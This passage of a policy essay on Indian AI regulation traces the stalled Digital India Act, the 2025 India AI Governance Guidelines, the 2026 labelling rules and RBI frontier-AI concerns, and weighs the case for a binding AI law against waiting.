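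Coordination could fix much of this. Regulators could agree on one definition, one scale for incidents and one officer where two would do the same job. They could also set a common minimum, such as letting anyone turned down by an AI system learn the main reason and ask a person to review the decision. That would narrow the gap between the rights of borrowers and insurance customers and leave less room for arbitrage, provided that every regulator accepted and enforced the minimum.

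Coordination between regulators does much less for a woman who is turned down for a job because of a biased screening model. If no regulator supervises the employer's hiring, there is none to take part. Extending general laws helps only in part. Data protection law governs how the employer handles her information, not whether the model treats her fairly, and consumer law fits poorly because she isn't buying anything.

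On 20 July 2023, the same summer in which Shekar and his colleagues were writing, TRAI (2023) issued recommendations on AI in telecommunications. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms, TRAI proposed a regulatory framework for every sector, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people, and an independent statutory authority to oversee AI. Such a framework could cover the employer, whereas Shekar and his colleagues' short-term plan relies on the regulators India already has.

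## Whether India needs an AI law

The Digital India Act, as MeitY sketched it, might have placed new duties on an employer whose biased screening model rejected women. In *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), slides for a meeting in Bengaluru on 9 March, the ministry proposed to define high-risk AI systems and regulate them through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". Users would gain rights against discrimination and automated decision-making. Companies would periodically assess their own risks, and a dedicated body would hear disputes.

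MeitY did not explain in its slides what would make a system high-risk, or whether a job applicant, who never touches the employer's software, would count as a user. It also classed AI as a type of intermediary, alongside search engines and online shops, and asked whether intermediaries should have any "safe harbour" at all. That question matters a great deal to a company that hosts other people's posts, but very little to an employer or a bank, which publishes nothing when it scores an applicant.

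The ministry planned to study foreign laws, draft a bill, consult on it and take it to the cabinet. According to an undated headline on the government's Digital India website, the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the draft was ready and would be "out soon". No published bill has been found. In November 2025 a MeitY committee was still recommending amendments to the Information Technology Act of 2000, which the Digital India Act would have replaced, so the plan had evidently stalled.

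### A single regulation, in the long term

In 2023, when the Digital India Act still looked likely, Shekar and colleagues listed it in their paper among the upcoming laws that would apply to AI. In one sentence on a general AI law, they said a "single consistent AI regulation" would be ideal for India in the long term, and that in the short term the country needed high-level coordination among regulators and policymakers.

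That sentence introduces a coordination plan whose steps rely on laws and regulators that India already had or was about to have. It doesn't call for an immediate law. The authors described Brazil's detailed bill earlier in the paper but proposed no comparable bill for India. But the sentence doesn't reject a law either. The authors' main worry was that regulators would interpret the same principles differently, and a single law is an obvious remedy for that.

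Their position is still vague. "Regulation" could mean an act of Parliament or a set of rules under an existing act. "Long term" has no date, and they named no event, such as a failure of coordination, that would show it was time to regulate. The sentence could be used to support passing a law in 2026 or waiting until 2035. Shekar was one of four signatories, so his own support for regulation may have been stronger or weaker than the wording they agreed on.

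### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The government's next major text on AI was a draft report on governance rather than a bill. A sub-committee that MeitY had set up in November 2023 published it on 6 January 2025, according to a response by the Centre for Internet & Society (CIS), a research non-profit. The draft recommended a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries and regulators would work together. CIS called it a welcome step. Another non-profit, IT for Change, wanted more on generative AI, bias and transparency, and suggested borrowing the European rule that anyone who deploys AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. A Mint columnist, in *The Report on AI Regulation*, liked the light supervision but feared that principles taken from the Global North would hold back Indian companies.

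More than 2,500 submissions came in, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to review them. MeitY released the final guidelines on 5 November. According to *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, the final text was meant to put into practice the principle-based approach outlined in the January report.

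The committee took its seven principles, or "sutras", from the RBI's FREE-AI report and adapted them for every sector:

- Trust, without which people won't adopt AI.
- People first, with humans in final control as far as possible.
- Innovation over restraint, which means preferring responsible innovation when other things are equal.
- Fairness and equity, including tests for discrimination against marginalised groups.
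- Accountability, assigned by function, risk and the care expected of each party.
- Systems that are understandable by design, with explanations for users and regulators.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability.

The committee concluded that, at this stage, "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It wanted sector regulators to govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. MeitY says existing law already covers many of these uses. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person.

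The committee preferred to amend existing laws where they fall short. It wanted a review of the law that bans prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads scans could help someone learn the sex of a foetus. It also found the Information Technology Act unclear about AI. The act defines an intermediary broadly enough to include a cyber cafe, but it is unclear how this definition applies to a system that generates content itself.

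The committee favoured graded liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on what it does, how much risk it could anticipate and how careful it was. A bank that tested its scoring model for bias and monitored its refusals would presumably be less liable than one that did neither. The committee left the detailed rules for later. Grading liability by care is fair to conscientious companies, but a woman wrongly refused a loan loses just as much when the bank was careful, and the Guidelines don't settle who should bear that loss.

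The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, fed by smaller databases that regulators or other authorised bodies could run. Companies and individuals would report harms, and companies could do so confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The aim is to learn which harms occur in India and why. Complaints would go separately to the organisation using the system, so the rejected applicant's report might help later applicants without getting her own case reviewed.

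To coordinate all this, the committee recommended an AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and made up of ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. The group would set overall policy, but the RBI and other regulators would keep their enforcement powers. It is unclear what the group could do if the RBI and the insurance regulator refused to agree on what fairness requires.

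By mid-2026 the expert committee existed. IAPP reports that MeitY's secretary chairs it and that its members include three industry associations and several academics.

The Guidelines also promote AI, mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build the domestic industry. By the end of August 2025, the Mission was offering subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models. Its data platform held 1,500 datasets and 217 models. It was also backing four start-ups to build Indian foundation models, with support worth up to a quarter of their computing costs, 60 per cent of it as equity. MeitY is responsible for both the adoption and the regulation of AI, and because its programme invests in AI companies, it has some reason to regulate them lightly.

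### The Guidelines beside the 2023 paper

The comparison below is based on the wording of the two texts. Shekar didn't make this comparison, and a resemblance between the texts doesn't show that the committee had read the paper.

| | 2023 paper | 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI law | Ideal in the long term | Not needed at this stage; new laws are a long-term step |
| Principles | Different sets for developers, deployers and the impact population | One set of seven for everyone |
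| Existing laws | Remove overlaps and extend non-technology laws | Find gaps and make targeted amendments |
| Liability | Depends on the impact and harm each party could cause | Depends on function, risk and care taken |
| Coordination | Among regulators, with no lead body | Led by the AI Governance Group |
| Reason to comply | Independent audits and government accreditation | Voluntary codes, encouraged by certificates, technical help and access to test environments |
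| Evidence of harm | Reported cases, used to choose five problem areas | Existing literature on risks, to be followed by a national incident database |

The two texts agree most on timing. Both start with coordination and existing law and leave room for legislation later. The committee came closer to saying what would prompt a new law, because it based its view on "the current assessment of risks" and expected new laws to respond to new risks and capabilities. It also provided for a lead body, which the 2023 plan lacked.

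The committee differed more with Shekar and colleagues on their paper's central idea, that each party should have its own principles at each stage of a system's life. It gave everyone the same seven principles. The Guidelines distinguish between developers, deployers and users mainly when discussing liability, which the committee wanted an amended Information Technology Act to clarify. They also give the public less to do. The committee trusted people to use AI responsibly, but it emphasised training programmes and complaint systems more than the self-education that Shekar and colleagues expected.

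The emphasis on safety also differs. In their advice on international cooperation, Shekar and his co-authors told governments to pursue safety, cooperation and growth together and not to sacrifice one for another, whereas "innovation over restraint" favours growth in cases of doubt. The practical gap may be small, because that principle applies when other things are equal, and they are not equal once a test has shown that a lending model marks women down. The difference would matter more if a bank wanted to launch an untested model.

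It is unknown whether Shekar would accept any of this. A limited search found no comment by him or The Dialogue on the January draft, the final Guidelines or the 2026 plan for a law, so there is no later statement to compare with 2023. The search did not cover his views on the IndiaAI Mission or reach The Dialogue's own website, the most likely place for a consultation response. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, and The Dialogue may well have made one. Shekar's remarks on a February 2026 panel, about company ethics and responsible AI as a selling point, are consistent with supporting either the Guidelines or a new law.

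### The turn towards legislation in 2026

MeitY made binding rules on AI-generated content before it announced any plan for a law. On 10 February 2026 it amended the rules for online intermediaries under the Information Technology Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The amended rules require synthetic content to carry a label and information about its origin, and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content once it has been flagged. Five days later, a government summary of the Guidelines still described India's framework as "principle-based". In April the ministry proposed a further change to the labelling rules, and it later extended the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to Chambers and Partners' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules*.

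These rules support the committee's claim that India can act on a specific harm without a new statute, since they took effect under an existing act just three months after the Guidelines came out. They apply only to intermediaries, though, so they cover a platform that carries a deepfake but not a bank's scoring model or an employer's screening tool.

In early June, meanwhile, the RBI gave banks and other institutions until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI, the most capable models. One of its deputy governors said publicly that the RBI and other regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, IAPP reports. On 24 June the RBI published draft guidance on managing the risks of models.

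The cyber threat fits badly into the 2023 scheme. If a criminal uses a powerful model to break into a bank, the bank may never have bought that model. The RBI can order the bank to strengthen its defences, but it has no obvious authority over the model's developer. A general AI law could at least place duties on developers that offer such models in India, though enforcing those duties against a foreign company would be difficult.

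On 9 July, MeitY's secretary said the government would begin drafting AI regulation. The RBI's concerns are a plausible reason for the change, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. The announcement is compatible with the Guidelines, which ruled out a separate law only "at this stage" and listed new laws among their long-term steps. But it came just eight months after they were published, sooner than "long-term" suggests. A limited search found no draft bill or consultation paper, so it remains unclear whether the government intends a comprehensive act, a narrow one or more amendments.

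### The case for a binding law and the case for waiting

Critics of the Guidelines doubt that voluntary measures will restrain the companies that most need restraining. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, described a framework that relies largely on industry self-regulation, and questioned whether the document should be called regulatory at all. In the lending example, a bank that suspected its model was biased could decline to publish a transparency report, and the Guidelines would give rejected applicants no new right to find out whether it was.

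Others had argued against delay before the final text appeared. In *Regulation.ai@India*, Ajay Kumar (2025) pointed out that India took almost five years longer than the European Union to put a data protection law in place, and wrote that it must avoid a similar delay with AI.

The drafters have a reasonable answer to the criticism that the framework lacks enforcement power. Existing laws remain binding, and the committee told regulators to enforce them promptly when an AI system breaks them. It recommended mandatory complaint mechanisms and expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, credited the framework for including trust and inclusion among its aims.

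This answer is convincing for deepfakes, where the law is fairly clear. It is weaker for the woman rejected by a screening model, because data protection and consumer law cover her case poorly. Some existing law was also not yet working. According to the committee, the data protection act that Parliament passed in August 2023 still lacked its rules in November 2025. That delay supports Kumar's argument, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from a new statute, which could be delayed just as long.

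The drafters argued that India should wait because it needs to know which harms AI causes there before it classifies risks, and because heavy requirements could slow adoption while the industry is young. They also expected the technology to keep changing. AI agents, which can act on their own and work with one another, may force governments to rethink their approach, so a law designed for today's products could become outdated. Meanwhile, voluntary measures would produce evidence to inform any binding rules. Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) similarly argued that the Guidelines' performance would show whether India needed a dedicated bill.

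But a voluntary system may not produce the evidence. A woman who doesn't know that software scored her application can't report it to an incident database. Her bank may not know that the score was biased, since few of the AI-using institutions in the RBI's survey kept audit logs. After a few years, a nearly empty database could mean that AI had done little harm, or that hardly anyone had been able to detect and report it. The drafters' test for a new law would give the same result in both cases.

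A short statute could avoid much of this problem without fixing a detailed list of high-risk systems. It might require organisations to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, keep records of those decisions and report serious incidents. The FREE-AI committee and TRAI have proposed versions of some of these duties for their own sectors, so banks and telecom operators would have less to change. The statute would most affect employers and others with no sector regulator. The drafters' best objection even to a law this narrow is that small firms would bear some cost, but Parliament could limit that cost by exempting minor uses.
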